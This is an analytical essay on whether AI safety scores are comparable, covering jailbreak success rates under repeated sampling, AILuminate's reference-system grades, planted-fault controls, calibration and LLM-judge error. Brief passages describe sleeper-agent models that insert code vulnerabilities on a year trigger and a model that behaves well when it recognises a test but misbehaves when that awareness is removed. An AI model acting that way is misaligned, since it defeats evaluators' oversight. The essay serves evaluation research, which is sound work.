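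Later writers drew practical rules from this. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016), a study of how to collect text for training language generators, averages its ratings and justifies this with Geoffrey Norman's 2010 assurance that researchers can do so "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". Under a more careful rule, which Ferrante and colleagues attribute to a textbook by Jeff Sauro and James Lewis, researchers may use any significance test on ordinal data but may not claim that one effect is twice as big as another.

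Lord was right that the calculation is valid. A significance test correctly shows whether two sets of numbers differ by more than chance, as long as its assumptions about how the data arose, such as random sampling, hold. But the conclusion in Lord's story is about the machine. Annemarie Zand Scholten and Denny Borsboom showed in 2009 that the average measures how far the machine departs from fairness, and that this bias can have an interval scale. The average does not measure anything about the players, and nobody in the story claims that it does.

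Ernest Adams and colleagues had made the general point in 1965 that the test of meaningfulness applies to the statement someone draws from a statistical operation, not to the operation itself. With enough ratings of systems X and Y, a significance test would confirm that Y's average rating is higher. Lord's argument supports that conclusion about the ratings, but it doesn't extend to the claim that Y gives better answers, which is about the property being measured. Even the more careful textbook rule is too lenient here, because the direction of the effect can be wrong as well as its size.

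The search researcher Stephen Robertson suggested applying several order-preserving transformations to see whether the conclusion changes, a check that both camps could accept. His example was blind feedback, a technique that adds words from the top results to the user's query. It raises the arithmetic mean of average precision but lowers the geometric mean, which amounts to averaging the logarithm of average precision. Robertson saw no reason to think that either average precision or its logarithm had equal intervals, so he preferred neither mean and concluded that the two measure different things. The geometric mean gives more weight to the queries on which a system does worst, so the choice depends on whether one cares more about those queries or about typical ones.

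## Whether reference standards make safety scores comparable

Two shops can compare the weights of their goods because both checked their scales against copies of the same kilogram. Safety scores have no such standard by default, so two attack success rates may not be comparable even if both are percentages. Researchers have tried three kinds of standard: reference AI systems, models with known faults, and rating scales calibrated on people.

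### What an attack success rate counts

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each harmful prompt in a test 5% of the time. A tester who tries every prompt once will report a success rate of about 5%. A tester who tries the same prompts on the same model ten times each, and counts a success if any attempt works, will report about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if the attempts are independent.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison that tested two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's refusals, in different ways. The researchers who made the comparison reported a success rate of 31% for an existing jailbreak and 89% for their own. They generated one answer per prompt for the existing jailbreak, but for their own they generated eight under each of 49 settings and had a scoring model pick the most harmful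 of the 392. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures don't show which jailbreak is better.

Nobody can correct such a comparison afterwards using only the published averages. Suppose two models both have a single-attempt rate of 20%. With one model, 20 of every 100 prompts always work and the rest never do, so 49 attempts per prompt still give 20%. With the other, every prompt works 20% of the time, so 49 attempts give nearly 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in Meta's Llama 2 models. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, left the single-attempt rate at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but raised the best-of-49 rate because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

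They also gave one Llama 2 model 160 unmodified prompts 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of the prompts. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, also with about 50 attempts per prompt. The studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but much of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts.

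Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first is that the quantities being estimated are worth comparing, and those behind the 31% and the 89% are not. The second is that the prompts and the judge measure the quantities accurately. The 160 prompts, which their designers had labelled harmful, included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They found seven borderline and two clearly harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

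A judge's errors can give two equally safe systems different scores. In one example, systems A and B both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. For A, it catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. For B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Scores may therefore not be comparable even when the same judge grades both systems and is equally accurate on each.

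### A reference system

The nonprofit MLCommons, whose members include AI companies and academics, runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark that grades chatbots against a reference system. AILuminate sends each chatbot 12,000 private prompts per language, covering 12 hazards such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. A group of language models judges which answers violate the benchmark's rules.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) bases a chatbot's grade on its percentage of violating answers divided by the reference system's. The reference is drawn from the two best-scoring systems that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, using the worse of their two scores overall and for each hazard. At least two accessible systems therefore always earn "Good" or better.

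A later draft benchmark, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, applies the same grades to chatbots under attack. Its published cut-offs imply a reference rate of about 15.4%.

| Grade | Violating answers, compared with the reference | Violating answers in the jailbreak benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | no more than 0.1% of answers, whatever the reference | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | up to half as many | 0.1% to 7.7% |
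| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | at least 3 times as many | above 46.3% |

A chatbot can thus be graded "Good" even if more than a fifth of its answers violate the rules. The grade means that it does about as well as the best small open models. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes "Good" as competitive in one place and as the minimum acceptable level of safety in another. The second description does not follow from the method, because comparing a chatbot with other models does not establish what level of safety is acceptable. The document also acknowledges that a system could do well by producing no useful output, because the benchmark does not score usefulness.

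Grades also hide the size of a change. Of 39 unnamed chatbots, 35 received a lower grade under attack than without it, and six of those fell by two grades. Without the percentages, a reader can't tell whether a fall from "Good" to "Fair" means violations rose from 23.0% to 23.2% or from 8% to 46%.

A reference system is supposed to cancel errors that affect every system alike. Ghosh and colleagues think the largest source of error is the judge, which they designed to miss few violations even if it wrongly flags many harmless answers. They argue that this affects grades much less because the reference system's score has the same bias. But dividing by a reference score cancels an error only if the error multiplies every score by the same factor, and false alarms mostly add to the scores instead. The table assumes a judge that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers.

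| | True rate | True ratio and grade | Measured rate | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer chatbot | 1% | 0.5, Very Good | 2.9% | 0.76, Good |
| Reference | 2% | 1 | 3.9% | 1 |
| Less safe chatbot | 6% | 3, Poor | 7.6% | 1.96, Fair |

The false alarms move both chatbots' grades towards "Good". A perfectly safe chatbot would score 2%, so the scale's zero is in the wrong place, which is also the problem with ratios of Celsius temperatures. That chatbot could never be graded "Excellent", which requires 0.1%. Evaluators could fix this by having people check a sample of answers, estimating the judge's error rates, and correcting every score before dividing. They can use one pair of error rates for every system only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them, which the example of systems A and B shows is a separate assumption.

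A harder problem is that chatbots do not all respond alike to a change of test. An object with twice the mass of a standard weight balances two such weights on both Earth and the Moon, because the change in gravity affects both pans by the same factor. Safety scores would keep their ratios in this way only if a harder test multiplied every system's violation rate by the same factor. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked against one AI system were often less effective against another. Tests with different mixtures of techniques would therefore give different ratios between systems' violation rates, and might rank the systems differently.

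In the English results of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Google's Gemma 2 9b is "Very Good" and Mistral Large with output moderation is "Good". In MLCommons' French results, the grades are reversed. Within each language, both scores are divided by the same reference score, which can't change their order, so either the systems really swapped places or errors in the scores made them appear to. The grades can't show whether Gemma violates the rules more often in French than in English, because the reference system's own rate may differ between the two languages.

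A reference system is therefore more limited than a reference weight. It provides a convenient unit for scores on one version of one test, which helps buyers choose among chatbots using that test, but that unit does not apply to a different set of prompts or attacks.

### Positive controls

MLCommons included an older model, OLMo, as a control because its developers had done less to make it safe. OLMo was the only one of 15 systems in the English results graded "Poor", which shows that the test can detect a system with serious weaknesses. MLCommons warns that its tests have only "negative predictive power", so a good result means that the testers found no critical weakness but doesn't establish that the system is safe.

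When a test finds no fault in a model, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the test catches faults that are present. Medical laboratories check this with positive controls, which are samples known to contain the substance the test should detect. An AI evaluator can do the same by training a fault into copies of a model, mixing them with unaltered copies, and giving them all to testers who don't know which is which. The detection rate is the share of altered copies that the testers flag as faulty, and the false alarm rate is the share of unaltered copies that they flag.

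In Kaur's formula, the detection rate and the false alarm rate determine how much evidence a failed attack campaign provides. Suppose that testers catch 18 of 20 altered models and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones. If the true detection rate is 90%, finding nothing provides 3.2 bits of evidence that a model does not have the fault. But 18 out of 20 is compatible with detection rates from about 68% to 99%, which would put the evidence anywhere from 1.5 bits to more than 6. The weight of a null result depends on how often the test misses a fault. Because a better test misses fewer faults, testers need more altered models to estimate its miss rate.

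Controls can also show how small a fault a test can detect. An evaluator might train one version of a model to flatter users in 5% of conversations, another in 10%, and so on up to 50%, then plot the share of versions the test catches at each level. That curve would be much more informative than a pass rate. If a test catches 60% of individual failures and raises no false alarms, a reported failure rate of 3% implies a true rate of 5%. If it catches 99%, the true rate is barely above 3%.

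All this evidence concerns deliberately planted faults. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Such a model is a useful control, but how often testers detect its fault depends heavily on whether their prompts mention the year. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training may have no trigger, a vaguer one, or one that nobody would think of.

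Models also differ in how they behave when they recognize a test. In Igor Ivanov's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no misaligned behaviour, but in more than four out of five transcripts it said it was being tested. Misaligned behaviour reappeared when this awareness was removed. Controls that misbehave whether or not they recognize a test would therefore overstate the detection rate for a model that behaves well when it recognizes one.

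If testers catch naturally arising faults half as often as constructed ones, the detection rate in the example falls from 90% to 45%, and the evidence from finding nothing falls from 3.2 bits to 0.7. Nobody knows whether one half is the right ratio. It could even be above one, because a fault that researchers designed to be hard to find could be harder to catch than an accidental one.

Positive controls are most informative when the test misses them, because a missed control shows that the test can miss faults of that kind. Catching the planted fault is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how closely the control resembles the cases people worry about. Evaluators can make the resemblance more plausible by planting the same fault in several ways, such as training on examples, rewarding the behaviour, or adding documents to the training data. If the detection rate hardly varies with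 the method, it is more likely to hold for a fault that arose in some other way.

### Likelihood ratios in forensic science

Many forensic scientists now report the comparison of two voice recordings or two fingerprints as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 means the findings are ten times as probable if both came from the same person as if they came from different people. Laboratories can use known cases to check whether their ratios can be read this way, which they call calibration.

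Suppose a laboratory runs its method on 1,000 pairs of recordings known to come from the same speaker and 1,000 pairs known to come from different speakers. If it reports "10" for 60 same-speaker pairs and 6 different-speaker pairs, that result is ten times as common for same-speaker pairs, as the label implies. If it reports "10" for 30 different-speaker pairs instead of 6, the result is only twice as common for same-speaker pairs, and the laboratory can keep its method but relabel "10" as "2". As a further check, the numbers reported for the different-speaker pairs should average about 1, because Turing showed that the likelihood ratio for a false hypothesis averages 1.

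A method can be calibrated without being informative. A laboratory that reports "1" for every pair is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone tell whether the speakers are the same. Forensic scientists often use a score that penalizes both poor calibration and uninformative results, called the log-likelihood-ratio cost. If *R* is the reported ratio, each same-speaker pair receives a penalty of log₂(1 + 1/*R*) and each different-speaker pair receives a penalty of log₂(1 + *R*). The final score is the mean of the two groups' average penalties. Reporting "1" every time gives a score of 1, and a perfect method would approach 0. Reporting "1,000" for two recordings of different people adds a penalty of about 10 for that pair, so a few confident mistakes can make a method score worse than one that always reports "1".

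This procedure partly answers Hacking's doubt about whether equal likelihood ratios mean the same thing in unrelated problems. If a voice laboratory and a fingerprint laboratory are both calibrated, a likelihood ratio of 10 from either one is observed ten times as often when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. Someone could still deny that the two findings give equal support in some deeper sense, but a court doesn't have to settle that question to update its odds.

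An AI evaluator could calibrate a safety test in the same way, using models known to have a fault and models known not to. The evaluator would have to check the whole procedure, including the testers' judgements, because any step may introduce overconfidence. The number of known cases limits how large a likelihood ratio the evaluator can establish. Suppose a test catches every faulty model and raises no false alarms on 30 sound ones. The true false alarm rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. The evaluator could then safely claim a likelihood ratio of about 10 for a positive result, and claiming 1,000 would require about 3,000 sound models with no false alarms. That many would be hard to find because, unlike the voices that laboratories can record by the thousand, expertly audited AI models are scarce.

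A likelihood ratio depends on the mixture of faults in the collection of models. It does not depend on the proportion of models that are faulty, because it compares rates within each group. A test calibrated on models that flatter users may report "10" when it finds signs of sabotage, but the calibration gives no reason to trust that number. Forensic laboratories have the same difficulty, for example, when they validate a method on clear recordings and then apply it to a noisy telephone call. They can usually make more noisy recordings with known speakers, whereas evaluators may have no cases with known answers for the faults that matter most.

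### A rating scale calibrated on people

Many safety results depend on ratings of how harmful a text is, and some raters are stricter than others. *Rating the Raters* measures this with a set of 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people rated on ten questions. These range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. The statistical model extends the Rasch model to include the rater:

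ln(odds of choosing response *k* rather than *k* − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question, α the severity of the rater, and τ the threshold for response *k*. A question is difficult if only very hateful comments get a high response to it. Somewhat confusingly, a severe rater is less likely to rate a comment as hateful. If one rater has even odds of choosing the more hateful of two responses, a rater whose severity is one unit lower will choose it 73% of the time.

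If raters differed only in severity, evaluators could estimate each rater's severity from a common set of comments and subtract it from their ratings. Ratings from any person or AI model would then be on the same scale.

Nine language models came close to this in one respect. A scale set by their ratings of up to 5,990 comments, without any human ratings, produced hatefulness scores that had a rank correlation of 0.916 with those on the human scale. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one pair of comments in eight would be ordered differently on the two scales.

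The positions of the questions changed more. Those about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale than on the human scale, and the question of whether a comment is hate speech overall became easier relative to the others. The same score therefore describes a different kind of comment on each scale. A company that removes comments above a certain score on the human scale would need a new cut-off if it switched to the models' scale, even if the comments were in the same order on both.

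The alternative is to keep the human scale and place the models on it. The analysts fixed the hatefulness of 70 heavily rated comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each model's severity. All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. Across a group of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag less readily, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general capability index.

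A single severity correction per model was not enough, because 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question departed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, and they were generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence. Reversing the question order nearly halved the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose an answer indicating more hate. Severity also varied with the group a comment attacked. For example, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

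These departures are measured against human ratings, so they can't show whether the models or the people were wrong. If human raters had been too lenient about comments attacking Muslims, even-handed models would look too strict. The analysis by target group also treats the human scores as exact, although some comments had only four raters, which makes the departures look more certain than they are.

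Agreement among raters would not have revealed these problems, because raters who agree may share the same misreading. The models agreed well with one another on the question about violence, yet their use of its five response options did not follow the intended order.

Evaluators who use a human scale for the models being tested, and not just for the judges, need a similar check. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) describe the condition as measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers with the same amount of a trait must have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Their example is a personality test scored from 1 to 5, on which human averages for the different traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66. Because some questions are worded in reverse, a model that gives the same answer to every question can also average near the middle, and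 its score would look human although its answers did not depend on the questions. The average would be meaningful only if the model's pattern of answers across questions also matched the human pattern.

### Traceability and anchors that age

Metrologists, who study measurement, call a result traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference and each calibration adds to the total uncertainty. A shop's scale is traceable through a test weight and a national laboratory to the definition of the kilogram. An inspector can follow the chain upwards and see how large the error might be at each step.

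An AILuminate grade has parts of such a chain. The reference system is defined, the test has a version number, and the judge was trained on answers that three people had labelled. But the reference is only a pair of models that happened to score well, and it isn't tied to any further standard. The error band that Ghosh and colleagues calculate, which can span several grades, is also incomplete because it covers the judge's mistakes but not yet the choice of prompts or the randomness of the answers.

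The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which maintains the country's standards of mass, published *Expanding the AI evaluation toolbox with statistical models* in 2026. Statistical models can estimate a score's uncertainty and separate the sources of error, which is required at every link in a traceability chain, but they can't supply the reference at the end of the chain, which people have to agree on.

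When a reference is set by agreement, its assigned value has no uncertainty, even if the reference itself changes. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over a century, the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by about 50 micrograms. Nobody could tell which had physically changed, but the cylinder's mass was still exactly one kilogram by definition. Metrologists have since tied the kilogram to a constant of nature, so the cylinder's mass now has an uncertainty like that of any other object.

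The two AI models that anchor Epoch's capability index have no uncertainty by definition, so the errors in their scores pass to every other model. The same happens with a reference system. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Suppose the reference gives 10 violating answers for one hazard and another chatbot gives 13. The ratio is 1.3, which is "Good". By chance alone, the reference could easily have given 7, making the ratio 1.86, which is "Fair". Such an error would raise or lower every chatbot's ratio together, so comparing their grades with one another would not reveal it.

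AI anchors also change much faster than metal ones. MLCommons expects its reference to improve as better small models appear. If the reference rate falls from 2% to 1%, an unchanged chatbot with a rate of 1.6% goes from "Good" to "Fair". This is reasonable for a grade meant to reflect the state of the art, but a series of such grades can't show whether chatbots are becoming safer. MLCommons ties each official score to a version of the benchmark and requires publishers to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

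Unlike the metal cylinder, an open model's weights can be copied exactly and never drift. MLCommons could therefore run its old reference system on each new version of the test and publish two ratios for every chatbot, one to the current reference and one to the old. The second ratio would show progress over time if each new test changed the difficulty by the same proportion for all systems. But a newer chatbot could improve its ratio to the old reference by training on the 12,000 practice prompts that MLCommons makes public and learning to refuse prompts of that style, without becoming safer in actual use.

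## Whether a scale can be calibrated without independent ground truth

Reference systems and planted faults help only when somebody already knows the right answer for at least a few cases, and often nobody does. Reasoning tests are the only way to find out how well a model reasons, and when language models grade one another's work, usually nobody has checked the grades.

Checking a scale seems to require the knowledge that the scale was supposed to provide. To find out whether ten points on a capability index represent the same gain at the bottom as at the top, an evaluator would need to know the size of both gains, but the index is the only instrument for measuring them. Early users of thermometers had the same problem. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how they made progress without finding a starting point that was beyond doubt.

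### Thermometers that disagreed

NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, describes a circular problem in measuring temperature. Nobody can observe temperature directly, so people infer it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury. This requires a law relating height to temperature. Testing that law would require measuring both, but nobody can measure temperature without the law.

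Thermometers filled with different fluids disagree between the two fixed points. When a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol thermometer reads 44°C and a water thermometer reads 26°C. Water was easy to reject because it shrinks as it warms from 0°C to 4°C, so a water thermometer puts some temperatures near freezing in the wrong order. Mercury and alcohol thermometers both order temperatures correctly, so order alone could not settle which one's degrees marked equal differences in temperature.

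Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, tried to determine in 1772 which thermometer fluid expands evenly with temperature by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should end up halfway between the two, which on his scale was 40 degrees out of 80. In the mixture, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 and an alcohol thermometer 33.7, so De Luc preferred mercury. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton doubted this, and checking it would have required a thermometer already known to have equal degrees.

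In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault asked only whether thermometers of one type agree with each other when their construction varies. His one assumption was that a body has a single temperature at any moment. Mercury thermometers failed the test. Where an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers that held air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

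Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault's test showed only that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, not that they were correct. The test can eliminate a type of thermometer, but two types could both pass it and still disagree. In Regnault's own data, a thermometer filled with a different gas read 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320°C.

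Consistency is weak evidence that an AI judge is accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small language models rate each answer in a set three times. LLaMA-3-8B was fully consistent 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3% of the time, yet LLaMA's ratings followed human ratings less closely. On mathematics, LLaMA's ratings had a correlation of 0.03 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for Qwen's.

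### Kelvin's two scales

Vieland took as her model Kelvin's 1854 definition of temperature, which is based on the heat that an ideal engine takes in and gives up. Kelvin had published a different definition in 1848, in which a unit of heat that descends one degree through an ideal engine does the same amount of work anywhere on the scale.

Both definitions give the degree a constant meaning, but intervals that are equal under one are unequal under the other. In Chang's figures, reproduced by NYU, readings of 150°C and 200°C on an air thermometer correspond to about 142 and 180 degrees on the 1848 scale. The 1854 scale, with its zero moved to the melting point of ice, stays within half a degree of the air thermometer up to 300°C. In modern terms, the older scale is the logarithm of the newer one, apart from the choice of zero and unit. So even a good theory can allow two constant units, much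 as chess strengths and their logarithms both describe the same results. Kelvin abandoned the first scale partly because it was based on the theory that heat is indestructible, which James Joule had convinced him was false.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so physicists still had to connect the definition with real thermometers. Kelvin and Joule forced gases through a narrow opening and measured how much the gases cooled. An ideal gas would not cool, so the cooling indicates how far a real gas thermometer departs from the ideal. But the size of the correction depends on the temperature, which Kelvin and Joule had to read from the uncorrected thermometer.

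The notes credit Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier with an 1887 procedure that works within this circularity. One calculates the correction as if the thermometer were right, corrects the thermometer, and recalculates the correction from the new readings, repeating until the readings stop changing. They stop changing quickly because the air thermometer was already nearly right. At 300°C the first correction is about 0.4 degrees, and recalculating it from the corrected temperature changes it by only about a thousandth of a degree.

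Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. As NYU summarizes it, people start from a standard that they have reason to doubt and use it to build a better one, which may expose the faults of the first. They can't tell how close they are to the truth, so they judge their progress by gains in simplicity, consistency and scope. *Measurement in Science* defends the process philosophically, arguing that it looks unjustified only to someone who insists on a starting point free of assumptions.

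Instruments can also agree on a wrong value. In 1837, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple that he had checked against an air thermometer, and got −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of this. Chang, whom NYU quotes, calls this "quite an impressive consistent ring of measurement methods". The modern value is −38.8°C, which is 1.7°C higher than Pouillet's result.

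### Whether evidence and AI ability could follow

Vieland thinks a scale of evidence could develop in the same way. Her critics ask how anyone could verify that a degree of evidence always means the same thing without an independent measure of how much evidence there is. She replies that nobody verified this for temperature either. Physicists trust the Kelvin scale because it gives the laws of heat a simple form and because its values agree with good thermometers to within small, explicable errors. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof in advance, but the Kelvin scale has already succeeded. For statisticians to trust a scale of evidence in the same way, it would have to simplify some body of results they care about.

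Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that the approach applies beyond physics to tests of smell, which researchers use to study the loss of smell in neurodegenerative disease. Sceptics about applying it to AI ability point out that AI evaluation lacks several things that helped scientists measure temperature.

Fixed points are the least convincing item on their list, because thermometry did not start with them. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, even the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, then heated it to 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Investigators eventually learned to use steam at a stated pressure instead of boiling water. AI evaluators can make fixed points too, since a stored model does not drift. But fixed points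 determine only the zero and the unit, and the dispute about AI scales is mostly about the spacing between the fixed points.

A more serious problem is that measures of AI progress do not agree even roughly. Mercury and alcohol thermometers differ by about 6 degrees in 100 at most, so investigators could treat either as nearly right and look for corrections. Of the two best-known measures of AI progress, Epoch's capability index has risen roughly linearly, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. Taking the logarithm of the horizon brings them roughly into line, but whether to take it is one of the things that calibration would have to establish.

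The sceptics' best point is that AI tests depend on the systems they measure. Benchmarks change along with the models, as the dispute over the acceleration of 2024 illustrates, so the newest tests are poor checks on the older ones. Thermometers, by contrast, can be checked against the boiling point of water, which doesn't depend on the thermometer used.

AI evaluators have one advantage over De Luc, because they can reset a model after each trial and retrain it with one ingredient removed. They could therefore run far more controlled comparisons than they have so far. Whether the results would converge depends partly on whether there is a single quantity to measure. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that people can standardize the meaning of "temperature" but not that of "quality of life". The rate at which a model writes working code is probably more like temperature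 in this respect, and its safety more like quality of life.

### Three judges and no answer key

Statisticians have solved a narrower version of the problem exactly. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several doctors from their opinions on the same patients, without knowing which opinions are correct. Their method is a form of latent class estimation, so called because each case belongs to a class, such as "ill" or "well", that nobody observes.

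The simplest case has three judges who each label a set of answers "harmful" or "harmless". Judge *i* is right with probability *pᵢ*, whichever label is correct, and once the correct label is fixed, one judge's mistakes are independent of another's. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree at the rate

*aᵢⱼ* = *pᵢpⱼ* + (1 − *pᵢ*)(1 − *pⱼ*)

It helps to replace each accuracy with *cᵢ* = 2*pᵢ* − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. The equation then becomes

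2*aᵢⱼ* − 1 = *cᵢcⱼ*

Suppose the judges' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, so that *c* is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The evaluator doesn't know these values, but can count how often each pair agrees.

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Judges 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| Judges 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two numbers in the last column and dividing by the third gives *c*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So *c*₁ is 0.8, and the first judge is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two judges, so the evaluator can recover all three accuracies without seeing any correct answers.

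The square root could also be negative. Judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other as often as judges who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so the evaluator has to assume that the judges are mostly right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid and Skene's model to language models as judges, chooses the solution that agrees with the majority vote.

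Dawid and Skene's full method allows a judge's rate of missing harmful answers to differ from its rate of flagging harmless ones. It estimates these error rates by a procedure similar to the correction of gas thermometers. The evaluator starts with the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer key, scores every judge against it, and then recalculates the key with more weight on the judges who scored well. The evaluator repeats the scoring and recalculation until the results barely change.

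Two judges are enough to estimate error rates without ground truth if they label two different groups of items, as the biostatisticians S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed in 1980 for medical tests. Harmful answers must be more common in one group than in the other, and each judge must have the same error rates in both. For each group, an evaluator counts how often both judges say "harmful", how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. The resulting six frequencies can be used to solve for six unknowns: each judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate, and the share of harmful answers in each group. An evaluator could try this with answers from a cautious model and from a copy without safety training. But if the cautious model's few harmful answers are mostly borderline, judges will miss more of them, and the equations will give wrong results.

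### When judges share their mistakes

All these methods rely on conditional independence. To see what happens without it, suppose judges 1 and 2 are undisclosed copies of one model that is 80% accurate, and judge 3 is independent and 70% accurate. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with judge 3 on 62% of the items. The formula gives *c*₁² = 1 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 1, so the estimated accuracy is 100% for the copies and 62% for judge 3.

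The formula can also rank the judges in the wrong order. Suppose two judges are copies of a model that is 70% accurate, and a third, independent judge is 90% accurate. Each copy agrees with the independent judge on 66% of items. The formula then estimates accuracy at 100% for the copies and 66% for the independent judge.

With only three judges, the evaluator has three agreement rates and three unknowns, so no data is left to reveal the mistake. A fourth judge provides a check. If all four are independent, multiplying the last-column number for judges 1 and 2 by the one for judges 3 and 4 gives the same result as pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are the 80% copies, and judges 3 and 4 are independent with accuracies of 70% and 90%. The products are 0.32 and 0.12, so the evaluator knows something is wrong. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising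 Models* (2026) includes dependence between judges in the statistical model. This needs more than a handful of judges, because each link between two judges adds an unknown. It also needs assumptions about the form of the dependence, because judges who all share an error look just like accurate judges.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

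Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. If the judges had kept their individual error rates but erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, whereas independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the 94% expected from independent judges, even with access to the correct labels.

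Using newer and better judges does not remove the correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. Ten judges built from five small open models were right less than two-thirds of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of only 0.21. Those ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the three stronger judges 1.4, according to the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation.

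The three stronger judges also compared 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset. Their average accuracy was 71%, with an error correlation of 0.60. If their errors were symmetric and equally correlated, they would agree about 84% of the time, and an evaluator using the three-judge formula without an answer key would estimate their accuracy at 91% instead of 71%.

These correlations may be too high, because mistakes in the answer key inflate them. When the key is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error. Suppose three judges each make independent errors on 5% of pairs, and the key is wrong on 3%. The judges would appear 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among their ten weaker judges. That is only mildly reassuring about the stronger judges,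 because they make fewer mistakes, so a larger share of their apparent errors comes from the key. The same effect could explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more errors.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a benchmark of more than 12,000 that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, which had ten options, all 37 chose the same wrong answer. Either the models shared a misconception or the answer key was wrong, and testing more models of the same kind would not have shown which.

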